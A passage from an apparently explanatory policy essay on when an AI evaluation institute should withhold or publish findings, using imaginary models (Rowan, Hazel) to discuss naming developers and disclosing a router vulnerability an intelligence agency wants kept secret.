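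A European drug regulator would have named the company. The argument for naming is stronger with medicines, because patients may already have taken the drug in a trial, whereas nobody outside the company has used Rowan. Leaving out the name may not hide who the developer is, though. If newspapers have reported that one company cancelled a model that spring, readers will guess. The institute can do little about that except leave out details that would confirm the guess.

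A year later, a reviewer looks at the withheld material. By then, the institute might be able to publish the test's design, but the marking scheme would stay secret. If the developer starts using Rowan inside the company or sells it under another name, the policy requires a record that includes the names. Otherwise, a company could cancel a model to avoid publicity and then quietly bring it back.

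### A flaw that an intelligence agency wants

A third imaginary model, Hazel, finds a previously unknown flaw in a router that thousands of small businesses use. An intelligence agency asks the institute not to tell anyone, because a hostile government uses the same router.

On release day, the institute publishes in the record that Hazel can discover unknown flaws in network equipment, since businesses need the warning and it doesn't identify the router. The institute sends details of the router's flaw to the government's existing process for software flaws, where it argues for telling the manufacturer.

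There is a good argument for disclosing the flaw. Keeping a flaw secret is most useful when nobody else is likely to find it, and the secret can lose its value quickly once the tool that found it is for sale. In 2017, Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND estimated that outsiders discover only about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws in a year. But once Hazel is on sale, anyone who buys it can use it to search the router for flaws. If 100 groups try, and each has an independent 2% chance (an invented figure) of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

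The agency may still win, for example if it knows that the hostile government is planning an attack and that the router is the only way to learn about it. In that case, the institute discloses in the log published with the report only that it removed a passage at another public body's request and that the removal doesn't affect its conclusion about Hazel. The committee receives the details, and the agency has to make its case again within a year, or sooner if someone else starts using the flaw.

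The policy can't stop a government from keeping the flaw. Hazel's developer may also have the test records, and it could warn the manufacturer itself unless the law or its agreement with the institute forbids this. If developers suspected that the institute regularly passed flaws to spies, they would have a strong reason to stop lending it their models. The institute should therefore tell developers, before any test begins, what it will do with the flaws their models find.
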